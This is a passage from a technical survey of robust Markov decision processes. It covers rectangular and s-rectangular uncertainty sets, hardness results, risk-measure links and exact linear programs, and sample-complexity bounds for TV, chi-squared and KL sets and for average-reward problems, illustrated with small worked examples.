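Rectangularity makes the 2005 theory tractable but, as in the urn example, can also make it too pessimistic. Suppose a stall sells umbrellas on its first day and ice cream on its second. Umbrellas earn 10 if it rains, and ice cream earns 10 if it stays dry. It rains each day with the same unknown probability p, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected total is 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10 for every p. Rectangularity lets the adversary choose p separately for each day, so it sets p = 0.3 on the first and p = 0.7 on the second, which makes the robust value 3 + 3 = 6. A robust planner would therefore accept an offer of 8 for the stall, although the stall's expected earnings are 10 under every p that the owner thinks possible.

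Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, object that rectangular planning assumes all parameters take their worst values at once, which rarely happens in practice.

### A distribution over kernels

*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Huan Xu and Shie Mannor, 2010; journal version 2012) restrains the adversary by using partial knowledge of which kernels are likely. The planner starts from nested sets of parameters, each with a confidence level. For example, p may lie between 0.45 and 0.55 with probability at least 0.8, and between 0.3 and 0.7 with certainty. The adversary can pick any distribution over p that satisfies both conditions, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward under the worst such distribution.

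Xu and Mannor showed that this problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP. Let U_1 ⊆ ... ⊆ U_n be the sets for one state, with confidence levels c_1 ≤ ... ≤ c_n = 1, and set c_0 = 0. The worst distribution puts probability c_1 on the worst point of U_1, c_2 − c_1 on the worst point of U_2, and so on. The expected next value is linear in the transition probabilities, so only the average of these points matters. The adversary may therefore choose directly from the set of possible averages:

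U = { Σ_i (c_i − c_{i−1}) p_i : p_i ∈ U_i }.

This step requires the parameters of different states to be independent. The process must also either visit each state at most once or draw new parameters at every visit, because otherwise the value contains products of the same random quantity.

With the confidence levels above, the lowest average p is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.42. In the last period of the shop example, ordering two then earns 2 + 10 × 0.42 = 6.2, more than the certain 6 from ordering one. With only the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, ordering two earns 5. The extra information raises the robust value of the stall from 6 to 8.4. The value stays below 10 because the adversary still treats the two days separately.

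This is the original meaning of "distributionally robust MDP". By contrast, a ball around a row of the kernel does not indicate which of its members are likely. Some papers continued to use the original model. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015), by Yu and Xu, allowed confidence sets that are disjoint as well as nested, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) added information about moments and statistical distance.

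### Linking the actions within a state

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use an observed history of the process to derive a confidence region that contains the true kernel with probability 1 − β. They then find the policy with the highest worst-case value over that region. With probability at least 1 − β, the policy's value under the true kernel is at least this worst-case value.

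A natural region contains every kernel under which the whole history is not too improbable. Its single constraint adds up the log-likelihoods of all observed transitions, so a kernel that fits one row badly has to fit the others well. A rectangular set discards this link between rows. Wiesemann and colleagues, and independently Le Tallec in a 2007 thesis, found that a planner can keep part of it. An uncertainty set U is *s-rectangular* if

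U = { P : P(· | s, ·) ∈ U(s) for every s },

where each element of U(s) specifies the next-state distributions for all actions in state s together. The adversary still treats states separately, but its choices for different actions in one state may depend on each other. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with stock control. It is natural to let the distribution of demand depend on the stock but not on the size of the new order. An (s,a)-rectangular adversary can answer a large order with low demand and a small order with high demand.

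The best policy against an s-rectangular adversary may have to randomise. Suppose the stall owner chooses between umbrellas and ice cream each morning. Either choice alone has a worst case of 3. If the owner tosses a fair coin, the s-rectangular adversary has to fix p before it sees how the coin lands, so the expected profit is 5p + 5(1 − p) = 5 for every p. An (s,a)-rectangular adversary would hold the expected profit to 3 by using p = 0.3 after umbrellas and p = 0.7 after ice cream.

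The Bellman equation now chooses a distribution over actions:

V(s) = max_{π(·|s)} min_{P ∈ U(s)} Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) [ r(s, a, s') + γV(s') ].

Value iteration still works, and if the sets are convex, some optimal policy needs no memory. But its action probabilities can be irrational. In Grand-Clément's example with two states, two actions and γ = 1/2, the best probability of the first action solves x² + 2x − 2 = 0, which gives √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

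Each backup is also harder to compute, since it involves all the rows of a state at once. Wiesemann and colleagues used general-purpose solvers, which restricts the method to small problems. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, exploit the structure of sets in which the rows of a state share a budget κ:

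Σ_a d_a( P(· | s, a), P0(· | s, a) ) ≤ κ.

For convex distances d_a, the minimum and maximum can be swapped. The value of the state is then at most θ exactly when the adversary can lower the expected value of every action to θ or below within its budget κ. To check this, the algorithm computes the smallest deviation needed for each action and compares the sum with κ. A search over θ then gives the backup. Ho and colleagues report that their algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary MDP methods.

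### Hardness when states are linked

Wiesemann and colleagues proved that even computing the robust value of a fixed policy is NP-hard if the uncertainty set may link different states in any way. For such sets, the best policy may also need both randomisation and memory.

Grand-Clément presents a short proof of the hardness result, adapted from Goh and co-authors. Take a network of n nodes and an MDP with one action, in which every visit to a start node earns 1. The adversary chooses the probabilities of moving along the links. The probabilities out of each node must sum to 1, and so must the probabilities into each node, which makes the rows depend on each other. Let τ be the number of steps until the process returns to the start. The value is 1/(1 − E[γ^τ]), so the adversary minimizes it by making returns rare. The condition on incoming probabilities keeps the mean return time at or below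 n, so the value is at least 1/(1 − γ^n). The adversary reaches this bound only if every return takes exactly n steps, which is possible only if the network has a tour that visits each node once. Deciding whether such a tour exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. The uncertainty set in this proof is a convex polytope, so convexity alone does not make the problem tractable when the rows of different states depend on each other.

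NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and the sets used in practice may be easier to solve. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies balls with a single limit on the kernel's total deviation. It notes that the hard instances require sets of very large diameter. It also loosely compares a small ball to a knapsack problem with a small budget, which is much easier than a general integer program. This comparison makes tractability plausible for small radii but does not prove it.

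### Limited deviations and common factors

Mannor and colleagues let the adversary move the parameters of at most D states away from their nominal values, with each deviation confined to a given set for that state. For the stall with a nominal p of 0.5 and D = 1, the adversary can worsen only one of the two days, so the robust value is 3 + 5 = 8.

If the adversary must name the D states in advance, the problem is NP-hard, even when each state's set is a line segment. It becomes tractable if the adversary may decide as the process unfolds and the decision maker observes each deviation afterwards. The limit D then counts periods, so a state may deviate on one visit and not on the next. The planner adds the number d of remaining deviations to the state and calculates backwards:

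V_h(s, d) = max_a min{ Q_h(s, d, a; P0), min_{P ∈ U(s)} Q_h(s, d − 1, a; P) }.

Q_h(s, d, a; P) is the reward of action a plus the expected value from the next period on, under kernel P and with d deviations left. The adversary either waits or uses a deviation now, and at d = 0 only the nominal term remains. Solving this problem takes about D times as much computation as solving the rectangular one.

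Mannor, Mebel and Xu extended the idea in 2016 to *k-rectangular* sets, where the adversary's past choices always leave it with one of at most k possible sets of options at the other states. The planner adds the label of the current set to the state. A limit of D deviations is the case k = D + 1, with one label for each number of deviations left, from 0 to D.

Goyal and Grand-Clément (2023) instead assume that a few common factors drive all transitions:

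P(· | s, a) = Σ_{i=1}^{m} u_i(s, a) w_i(·).

The known weights u_i(s, a) are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the adversary chooses each distribution w_i from a separate set. If rewards depend only on the state and action, the worst w_i is the one with the lowest expected next value. Because no weight is negative, the same w_i is worst for every state, as the Bellman equation requires. The d-rectangular linear models used for large state spaces use the same idea. The stall does not fit this model because rain helps on one day and hurts on the other.

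To be tractable, the k-rectangular model needs a larger state and the factor model restricts the rewards. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Grand-Clément and co-authors that, if rewards are unrestricted, (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets are essentially the only ones with a general Bellman equation.

### Does the adversary commit once or move at every step?

The stall's value also depends on when the adversary chooses p. The value is 6 if the adversary chooses p anew each morning and 10 if it must commit to a single p. Li and Shapiro (2023), in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, call the first problem the game formulation and the second the static formulation. In the game, nature sees the current state and then picks a kernel. A Bellman equation holds for any uncertainty set, because once the policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary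 MDP with kernels as its actions. The static problem can have a different value, but the usual rectangularity conditions are enough to make the two values equal. Whether rectangularity is too pessimistic therefore depends partly on which adversary is more like the real environment.

Wang and colleagues examined whether the Bellman equation holds under 36 combinations of assumptions about the decision maker and the adversary. Each one's choices may depend on the full history, on the current state and time, or on the current state alone. The adversary's uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular or s-rectangular, and convex or not, and the decision maker can or cannot randomise. The equation fails in only five combinations. In all five, the set is s-rectangular, the adversary has less memory than the decision maker, and either the set is not convex or the decision maker cannot randomise.

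The Bellman equation fails because the decision maker can learn. In an example from Grand-Clément, the process alternates between a choice and its outcome. The first action leads to a good outcome, worth 1, with probability p, and the second does so with probability 1 − p. The adversary permanently fixes p at either 0 or 1. Without memory, the best policy is to toss a coin every time, which is worth 2.37 at γ = 0.9. With memory, the decision maker can toss once, see which action works and then always take it, which is worth 4.29. The Bellman equation gives 2.37. If the adversary may also use values between 0 and 1, it sets p = 1/2. The decision maker then has nothing to learn, and 2.37 is correct with or without memory.

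Wang and colleagues advise choosing the adversary to match how the environment is likely to change. An adversary limited to one fixed kernel suits a new environment that is still an MDP with the same states. If hidden variables affect the environment, transitions from the same state can depend on what happened earlier, so an adversary with memory is the better model.

### The link to risk measures

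A robust value can also express aversion to risk under a known kernel. The *conditional value-at-risk* of a reward at level α, written CVaR_α, is the average of its worst fraction α of outcomes. If the next value v has nominal distribution q, then

CVaR_α(v) = min{ Σ p(s') v(s') : p is a distribution with p(s') ≤ q(s')/α for every s' }.

A planner who applies CVaR at every step is therefore solving an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP. The worst-case mean over the unrestricted TV ball also has an exact CVaR form, (1 − σ) CVaR_{1−σ}(v) + σ min v, because the adversary moves probability σ from the best outcomes to the worst one.

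The equivalence holds for *nested* risk, which applies the risk measure again at each step. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chávez and Li, 2026) studies *static* risk, which applies the measure once to the total cost. At α = 0.5, nested CVaR lets the adversary multiply the probability of a ten-step path by up to 2^10 = 1,024, while static CVaR limits the factor to 2. Static risk measures generally have no Bellman equation in the original states, but Chávez and Li obtain one by including the accumulated cost in the state.

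### Linear programs and exact solutions

Value iteration only approximates the best robust value, and the usual exact linear program for MDPs becomes nonconvex in the robust problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik found a convex formulation of a smoothed version of the problem, but the formulation required exponentially large coefficients. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, then constructed an exact linear program for any (s,a)-rectangular set described by finitely many linear inequalities with rational coefficients. For a fixed discount factor, the program's size is polynomial in the size of the input.

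Their construction starts from robust policy iteration. Let T be the smallest k with γ^k < (1 − γ)/2, which is 29 at γ = 0.9 and 528 at γ = 0.99. The gap of an action is the loss from taking it once and receiving the best robust value afterwards. If the current policy is not optimal, let g be the largest gap among the actions it uses.

1. The policy's robust value is at most g/(1 − γ) below the best.
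2. Each update multiplies the shortfall by at most γ, so after T updates it is below g/2.
3. A policy that still used the action with gap g would have a shortfall of at least g. That action therefore never returns.

Every state has at least one action with zero gap, so the method can discard at most SA − S actions and finishes within (SA − S)T updates.

Zhong and Ye write out all these rounds as linear constraints. Weights in the objective, which are powers of a large integer, make the solution settle each round before the next. With 100 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9, the exponent reaches about 145,000, so the program is of little use for computing a policy in practice. Its value is theoretical, because any general advance in linear programming now carries over to these robust MDPs.

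The same analysis of policy iteration yields *strongly polynomial* algorithms, in which the number of arithmetic operations does not depend on how many digits the input probabilities have. Earlier in 2026, Asadi and co-authors proved such bounds for TV (ℓ1) balls and for ℓ∞ balls, which limit the largest change in any single probability. Zhong and Ye improved these bounds and covered more sets, including Wasserstein balls, which are based on how far probability must move between states. All positive entries in the table assume a fixed γ.

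| Uncertainty set | Exact linear program of polynomial size | Strongly polynomial algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| TV and ℓ∞ balls | Yes | Yes |
| Intervals, weighted ℓ1 balls, Wasserstein balls | Yes | Yes |
| Any (s,a)-rectangular polytope | Yes | Open; would imply one for linear programming itself |
| KL and χ² balls | Not covered, because their boundaries are curved | Not covered |
| s-rectangular sets | Not in general, because solutions can be irrational | Not covered |

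For the sets in the first two rows, exact robust planning is thus in the same broad complexity class as ordinary planning. Fixing γ matters because T grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon. If γ is part of the input, a polynomial-size linear program for robust planning that could be built in polynomial time would also solve parity games in polynomial time, and whether that is possible is a long-standing open problem.

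### How large should the set be?

One way to choose the radius without guessing is to calibrate it statistically, as Wiesemann and colleagues do. The resulting policy comes with a guarantee.

The guarantee can hold with much higher probability than stated, however, because a policy may reach its promised value even when the true kernel lies outside the set. Only errors that lower the policy's value matter. For a row with 100 possible next states and 1,000 observations, Iyengar's chi-squared rule gives a 95% KL radius of about 0.062, which lets the adversary lower the mean next value by about 0.35 standard deviations. That is almost seven times the margin of 0.052 standard deviations needed for a one-sided 95% confidence limit on the mean when the value function is fixed in advance. In practice the margin usually has to be larger than 0.052, because the value function comes from the same data.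 The ball must also be larger if the confidence statement is to hold for all SA rows at once.

Calibration cannot cover changes of environment, so the radius for them is a design choice. Wang and colleagues describe the trade-off between an adversary too weak to cover changes that the policy could meet and one so strong that the policy must prepare for unrealistic cases. One practical approach is to solve the problem for a range of radii and see where the policy changes. In the last period of the shop example, the robust order falls from two units to one at a TV radius of 0.1. The shopkeeper therefore only has to judge whether the probability of a second customer could fall by more than 0.1, rather than settle on an exact σ. Penalty-based robust MDPs replace the radius with a penalty on deviations, but someone still has to choose the size of the penalty.

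Structural limits such as D can be set partly by judgement and partly by calculation. If each of 100 states deviates independently with probability 0.02, the bound of Mannor and colleagues implies that, with probability at least 95%, no more than six deviate. The 0.02 is a judgement, but it may be easier to defend than a KL radius.

A planner who faces both estimation error and a change of environment needs an uncertainty set that covers both. With TV, the planner can add the two radii. If the estimated row is within 0.1 of the nominal row, and the new environment's row is within 0.2 of the nominal row, then a ball of radius 0.3 around the estimate contains the new environment's row. KL and χ² do not satisfy the triangle inequality, so adding their radii does not guarantee this.

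## 2021 to 2026: how many samples a simulator must supply

A planner that knows the uncertainty set can solve the problem with the robust Bellman equation. From 2021, researchers asked how much data a learner needs when it does not know the nominal kernel at the centre of that set. The radius σ is fixed in advance to cover changes in the environment, so the learner needs samples only to estimate the nominal kernel. In the simplest version, the learner has a generative model, so it never has to explore.

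In an ordinary MDP, about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples are enough to find an ε-optimal policy, and no algorithm can do it with fewer on every problem. (This and all later bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.) At γ = 0.99, where values range from 0 to 100, that is 10⁶/ε² samples for each state-action pair. For several years nobody knew whether robust MDPs need more or fewer samples than ordinary ones.

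### Estimate the kernel, then plan

Most of the results concern one algorithm, the plug-in method.

1. For every state and action, draw N next states from the simulator.
2. Let P̂(s' | s, a) be the fraction of these draws that gave s'.
3. Run robust value iteration with balls of radius σ around P̂ instead of P0, using the dual formulas for each backup.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest resulting value.

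Suppose the shopkeeper simulates 100 periods and sees two customers in 46 of them. With a TV radius of 0.2, the estimated set for the probability of two customers runs from 0.26 to 0.66, while the true set runs from 0.3 to 0.7. The estimated robust profit from ordering two units in the last period is then 4.6 instead of 5.

Computation adds little to the difficulty. Shi and colleagues need only about log(N/(1 − γ)) passes of value iteration, and their guarantee holds for any other planner that solves the estimated problem equally well. The statistical error is the hard part. Let π* be the best robust policy and π̂ the policy that the method returns. The loss from using π̂ is the sum of three differences:

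- the true robust value of π* minus its estimated value,
- the estimated value of π* minus that of π̂,
- the estimated value of π̂ minus its true value.

The middle term is at most the planner's error, because π̂ is nearly the best policy in the estimated model. The last term is the hardest to bound, because π̂ depends on the same samples as the estimated model.

### The first bounds

*Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2021) and *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang) gave the first bounds for all three measures of distance. The table shows the number of samples that each pair of analyses found sufficient, where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability of the nominal kernel.

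| Set | Panaganti and Kalathil | Yang, Zhang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| TV | S²A / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | S²A / (σ²(1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| χ² | S²A(1 + σ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | S²A(1 + σ)² / ((√(1 + σ) − 1)²(1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| KL | S²A e^(1/(1 − γ)) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | S²A / (p_min²(1 − γ)⁴ε²) |

At γ = 0.99, the exponential factor in the first KL bound is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. It comes from the KL dual formula, which averages exp(−v/λ) over next states whose values v can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). The second KL bound avoids the exponential but contains a factor of a million if the rarest transition has probability 0.001. The TV and χ² bounds in the right-hand column grow without limit as σ goes to zero. The problem becomes an ordinary MDP in that limit, so the growth must come from the analysis.

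The factor S² comes from the dependence between the samples and the estimated value function. A standard bound on the error of a sample mean applies to a function chosen before the samples are drawn. Proving the bound for all value functions handles the dependence, but these functions form an S-dimensional set, which adds an extra factor of S. Shi and colleagues avoid this extra factor with a leave-one-out argument. For each state, they construct an auxiliary model that replaces the samples from that state with a single number. The auxiliary model's value function does not depend on the replaced samples, and the bound has to hold only for a grid of values of that number.

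Before their work, every upper bound on the number of samples needed for robust learning was above the number needed for an ordinary MDP, and every lower bound was at or below it. The bounds therefore left open whether robust learning needs more samples than ordinary learning, fewer, or the same number.

### How a TV adversary narrows the range of values

For TV sets the answer follows from a short calculation. Fix a policy, and let M and m be its highest and lowest robust values over all states. In any state, the adversary may take probability σ away from the likely next states and give it to the state with value m. The worst expected next value is therefore at most (1 − σ)M + σm. No reward exceeds 1, so the Bellman equation at the best state gives

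M ≤ 1 + γ[ (1 − σ)M + σm ].

Subtract m from both sides and use γm ≤ m:

M − m ≤ 1 + γ(1 − σ)(M − m),  and so  M − m ≤ 1 / (1 − γ + γσ).

The range of values is at most min{1/(1 − γ), 1/σ}, up to a factor of 1/γ. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, this simpler bound is 10, while the exact expression is 1/(0.01 + 0.099), or about 9.2. In an ordinary MDP with the same discount factor, values can differ by as much as 100.

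A two-state example attains the bound. One state gives a reward of 1 in every period and the other gives 0, and under the nominal kernel the process never leaves the state it starts in. With a discount factor of 0.99, their ordinary values are 100 and 0. A TV adversary with radius σ = 0.1 can move the process from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.1 per period, which lowers the value of the good state to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 9.2. The advantage of starting in the good state then lasts about 1/σ periods, whatever the discount factor.

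### From the range to the number of samples

If the value function has range R and the learner takes N draws per state-action pair, the error in an estimated mean is about the standard deviation of the next state's value divided by √N. These errors add up over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) periods. If the standard deviation were close to R in every period, the learner would need about R²/((1 − γ)²ε²) draws per pair. In an ordinary MDP, R is about 1/(1 − γ), so this comes to 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), which is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

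The next value cannot fluctuate that much in every period, because the variances of successive periods add up to the variance of the total reward. Using this fact, Shi and colleagues bound the accumulated standard deviation by a constant times √R/(1 − γ). The number of draws per pair then drops to about R/((1 − γ)²ε²), and inserting the range gives the total for TV sets:

SA / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × min{ 1/(1 − γ), 1/σ }.

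Two other features of TV sets help the proof. First, the learner samples from the nominal kernel while its errors accumulate along paths generated by the worst kernel, but the variance of the next value differs between the two kernels by at most 2σR², because the worst kernel moves at most probability σ. Since σR is at most about 1, this difference is at most a constant multiple of R. Second, the TV dual formula takes its minimum over all states, reachable or not, so the learner need not find out which next states are possible.

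At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives 10⁵/ε² draws per state-action pair, a tenth of what an ordinary MDP needs. For σ below 1 − γ = 0.01, it gives the same number as for an ordinary MDP. The theorem covers γ of at least 1/4, every σ between 0 and 1, and ε up to 1/√max{1 − γ, σ}, which is about 3.2 when γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1. It shows how the required number of draws grows, but it is of no use for choosing N in practice, because the constant in the proof's error bound is 1,508 and the sample size depends on its square.

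Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better, for σ up to a constant just below 1. Their hard example has a state that earns nothing and a state that earns 1 for ever. From the first state, one action leads to the second with probability about 1/R, and another does so with a probability lower by Δ. Choosing the wrong action lowers the expected next value by about ΔR in each period, or about ΔR/(1 − γ) in total. This total loss is ε if Δ is about ε(1 − γ)/R. Distinguishing two probabilities near 1/R that differ by Δ takes about (1/R)/Δ² draws, which for this Δ equals R/((1 − γ)²ε²), the same as the upper bound.

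With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the ordinary learner must distinguish a probability of about 0.01 from one that is 0.0001 lower. For the robust learner with σ = 0.1, the probability is about 0.1 and the difference is 0.001. The robust problem is easier because the same error in a transition probability does less harm when all states have similar values.

The saving depends on holding ε fixed in absolute terms. If the learner instead wants an error of 1% of the range, the ordinary problem with a range of 100 takes 10⁶ draws per pair, while the robust problem with a range of 10 takes 10⁷. The saving also depends on the unrestricted TV ball, because in the proof the adversary moves probability to the lowest-valued state even if the nominal kernel never leads there. An adversary confined to the restricted TV set could not do this in the two-state example, so the values would stay at 100 and 0.

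### Chi-squared sets and rare events

Under χ² sets, robust learning can cost much more than ordinary learning. Shi and colleagues prove that the plug-in method needs at most about

SA(1 + σ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

samples for any σ > 0. This was the first bound for discounted problems with χ² sets that grows only linearly with S. Their lower bound equals the ordinary cost for σ below (1 − γ)/4, and for larger σ it is

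SAσ / ( min{1, (1 − γ)⁴(1 + σ)⁴} ε² ).

At σ = 1 both bounds are of order SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). With γ = 0.99 that is about 100 times the ordinary cost.

The machine from the start of the report illustrates the reason. It earns 1 per period until it breaks, which happens with nominal probability q each period. A χ² adversary can raise this probability to q + √(σq(1 − q)). For q = 0.0001 and σ = 1, that is about 0.0101, a hundredfold increase. If the learner mistakenly estimates q as 0.0002, the machine's ordinary value at γ = 0.99 falls from 99.0 to 98.1, but its robust value falls from 50.0 to 41.3. A TV adversary would not magnify the error, because it would add the same amount to the true and estimated probabilities.

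The square root also explains how many extra samples are needed. The standard error of the estimate of q is about √(q/N). The adversary's worst-case probability is about √(σq), and its slope in q is ½√(σ/q). Multiplying the standard error by this slope gives an error of about ½√(σ/N) in the worst-case probability, no matter how rare the event is. In an ordinary MDP, the hard cases involve probabilities near 1 − γ, whose standard errors are about √((1 − γ)/N). When σ is near 1, the robust problem therefore needs about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples to reach the same error.

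A learner can also miss a rare event. The machine has a 0.37 probability of never breaking in 10,000 simulated periods. In that case, the estimated χ² set contains no kernel under which the machine can break, and the method values it at 100 instead of 50.

The upper and lower bounds are still far apart for large radii. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 100, the upper bound is about 10¹⁰/ε² draws per pair and the lower bound about 100/ε². The lower bound falls as σ rises from 1 to about 100, then grows in proportion to σ and again exceeds the number of samples an ordinary MDP needs near σ = 10⁶. This gap matters little in practice, because an adversary with σ = 100 can already make certain any event whose nominal probability is above 1%.

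### KL sets, radius by radius

KL sets took the longest to analyze. After the first bounds, researchers lowered the bound on the number of samples the plug-in method needs to SA/(p_min(1 − γ)⁴ε²), where p_min is the probability of the rarest transition. Early bounds were weaker for model-free methods, which update value estimates directly and store no kernel. According to the comparison in Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper on KL sets, the bounds for these methods improved from scaling with 1/p_min⁶ to 1/p_min³ and then to 1/p_min, mostly with a fifth power of the effective horizon.

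None of these bounds approached the ordinary cost as σ went to zero. Wang and colleagues proved bounds that do, along with lower bounds for every radius. For σ up to 1, the plug-in method needs at most about

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) × [ min{ e^(2σ/p_min), 1 + 2√σ/p_min, 2/p_min } + √σ/(1 − γ) ]

samples. If σ is below both (1 − γ)² and p_min, the bracket is a constant and the cost is that of an ordinary MDP. For σ between 1 and log(1/p_min), the bracket becomes

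1/p_min + e^σ/(1 − γ).

The proof bounds the statistical error in the worst-case mean by the variance of the value function under the worst kernel. It then bounds the variance accumulated along worst-case paths as in an ordinary MDP.

Two hard examples supply the lower bounds. For σ from 1 − γ up to log(1/p_min), and p_min of at most 1/8, every algorithm needs at least about

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) × max{ 1, σe^σ/(1 − γ), σ²(1 − γ)/p_min }

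samples on some problem. This holds only for quite small ε, below about 0.016 for γ = 0.99 and σ = 1. For σ below 1 − γ, Wang and colleagues use an earlier result by Shi and Chi that the ordinary cost is necessary.

The next table evaluates these formulas for γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.001. The entries are multiples of the number of samples an ordinary Markov decision process needs. They omit the unknown constants, so only their orders of magnitude are meaningful.

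| KL radius σ | Sufficient | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 210 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 670 | 11 |
| 1 | 1,300 | 270 |
| 3 | 3,000 | same order |

The bounds agree at both ends of the range of σ and differ most near σ = 1 − γ. If p_min is at least 1 − γ, the gap is at most about 1/√(1 − γ), which is 10 here. If p_min is smaller, the gap can reach about √(1 − γ)/p_min. The lower bound for σ just under 1 − γ does not account for robustness, so there may be room to raise it.

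At σ = log(1/p_min), about 6.9 in this example, the problem changes character. The ball around every row is then large enough for the adversary to put all probability on the reachable next state with the lowest value, and the robust Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ min{ V(s') : P0(s' | s, a) > 0 } ].

This is the worst-path problem, in which the planner maximizes the lowest possible total reward. The learner needs to know which next states are possible but not their probabilities, so seeing each one once is enough. Wang and colleagues conclude that about SA/p_min samples are necessary and sufficient, regardless of ε. With p_min = 0.001, a given transition has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in about 4,600 draws.

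Just below this threshold, the lower bound at γ = 0.99 exceeds 10¹¹/ε² draws per pair. A slightly more pessimistic planner can therefore need far less data, because its decisions use almost none of the information the data could provide.

### The three measures compared

The radius σ means different things under different measures, so a fair comparison has to match the radii. This one again uses the smallest balls that include the shift from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.7), with γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.001. The sample counts are again multiples of the count for an ordinary MDP, ignoring constants.

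| Measure | Radius | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| χ² | 0.16 | 9 | 120 |
| KL | 0.082 | 9 | 600 |

All three adversaries can make the same change to a fair coin, but the number of samples needed to learn differs by a factor of at least 100. With χ² and KL sets, the learner must know the probabilities of rare transitions very accurately, even though these sets look milder because they don't let the adversary add new transitions. The TV adversary can use transitions that never occur in training, but this doesn't increase the number of samples a learner with a simulator needs.

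Clavier and co-authors showed in 2024 that the favourable TV rate, including the factor min{1/(1 − γ), 1/σ}, is also optimal for balls defined by an L_p distance, (Σ |p(s') − q(s')|^p)^(1/p) with p ≥ 1. The range calculation suggests a reason. Moving probability σ/2 to the worst state changes the L_p distance by at most σ, so every such adversary can end an advantage after about 2/σ periods.

It also covers R-contamination sets, in which the adversary replaces a fixed fraction of the nominal distribution with one of its own choice. Wang and colleagues cite a published bound of SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) for these sets, which is probably far from the best possible.

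### Average reward

For a process that runs indefinitely, such as a data network, the long-run average reward per period can be a better objective than a discounted total. In the robust version, the goal is to find the policy with the highest long-run average under the worst kernel.

The discounted theory does not carry over directly to the undiscounted case. Its bounds contain powers of 1/(1 − γ), which grow without bound as γ approaches 1. The Bellman operator also stops being a contraction, because adding a constant to the value function adds the same constant to its output, so two functions that differ by a constant stay the same distance apart.

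The long-run average can also jump when a transition probability changes slightly. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) gives an example in which a state without reward leads, with probability x per period, to a state that earns 1 per period forever. The long-run average is 1 for every positive x, because the process eventually reaches the second state, and 0 for x = 0. The discounted value, multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on the same scale, changes smoothly. At γ = 0.99, it is about 0.01 for x = 0.0001 and 0 for x = 0. A learner needs about 1/x draws to see the transition once. Because x can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples could be enough for all such problems.

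Wang and Atia study planning with a known uncertainty set and allow different starting states to have different long-run averages. Building on earlier work, they show that the rescaled discounted values converge to the best robust averages as γ approaches 1, and that one deterministic policy attains these averages from every state. There may be no single worst kernel, in which case the adversary can only come arbitrarily close to the worst case. In their Bellman equations, the agent and the adversary both compare long-run averages first and use short-run rewards only to break ties.

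For learning, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, rule out the different averages by assumption. Under every policy and every kernel in the set, the process must end up in the same group of recurring states wherever it starts. The best robust average ρ is then a single number, and it satisfies

ρ + h(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + min_{p ∈ U(s,a)} Σ_{s'} p(s') h(s') ].

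The function h, called the bias, measures the head start that each state gives over the others. Its range replaces the effective horizon. Let H_σ be the smallest range of any solution h, or 1 if that is larger, and let H_0 be the same quantity for the nominal kernel. Either can be much larger than the other. With TV sets of radius at most σ, and ε now an error in reward per period, the necessary and sufficient number of samples is about

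- SA min{H_0, H_σ}/ε² if σH_0 is below about ε,
- SA (min{H_0, H_σ} + σH_σ²)/ε² if it is above.

The cases differ because some policy that is optimal for the nominal kernel loses at most σH_0 per period under the worst kernel. If σH_0 is less than ε, the learner can ignore robustness and solve the nominal problem. Earlier upper bounds by Roch and co-authors (2025, 2026) grew with the square of range parameters that are at least as large as H_σ.

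The algorithm turns the problem into a discounted one. It estimates the kernel, sets γ = 1 − ε/(3H_σ), and returns the best robust policy for that discount factor. With H_σ = 10 and ε = 0.03, this gives γ = 0.999. If H_0 is below H_σ and 7σH_0 is at most ε, the algorithm solves the nominal problem instead, with γ = 1 − ε/(20H_0). The discount factor has to be close enough to 1 to approximate the long-run average, but not so close that the estimation error becomes too large.

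For the robust branch, solving the discounted problem to within an error of H_σ is enough. The usual discounted bound would then give SAH_σ/ε³, which is too high by a factor of at least 1/ε when the extra robust term is small. Yang and colleagues reach the better rate mainly by showing that the discounted values also vary by only about H_σ across states, so the estimation error depends on H_σ rather than on the much longer effective horizon.

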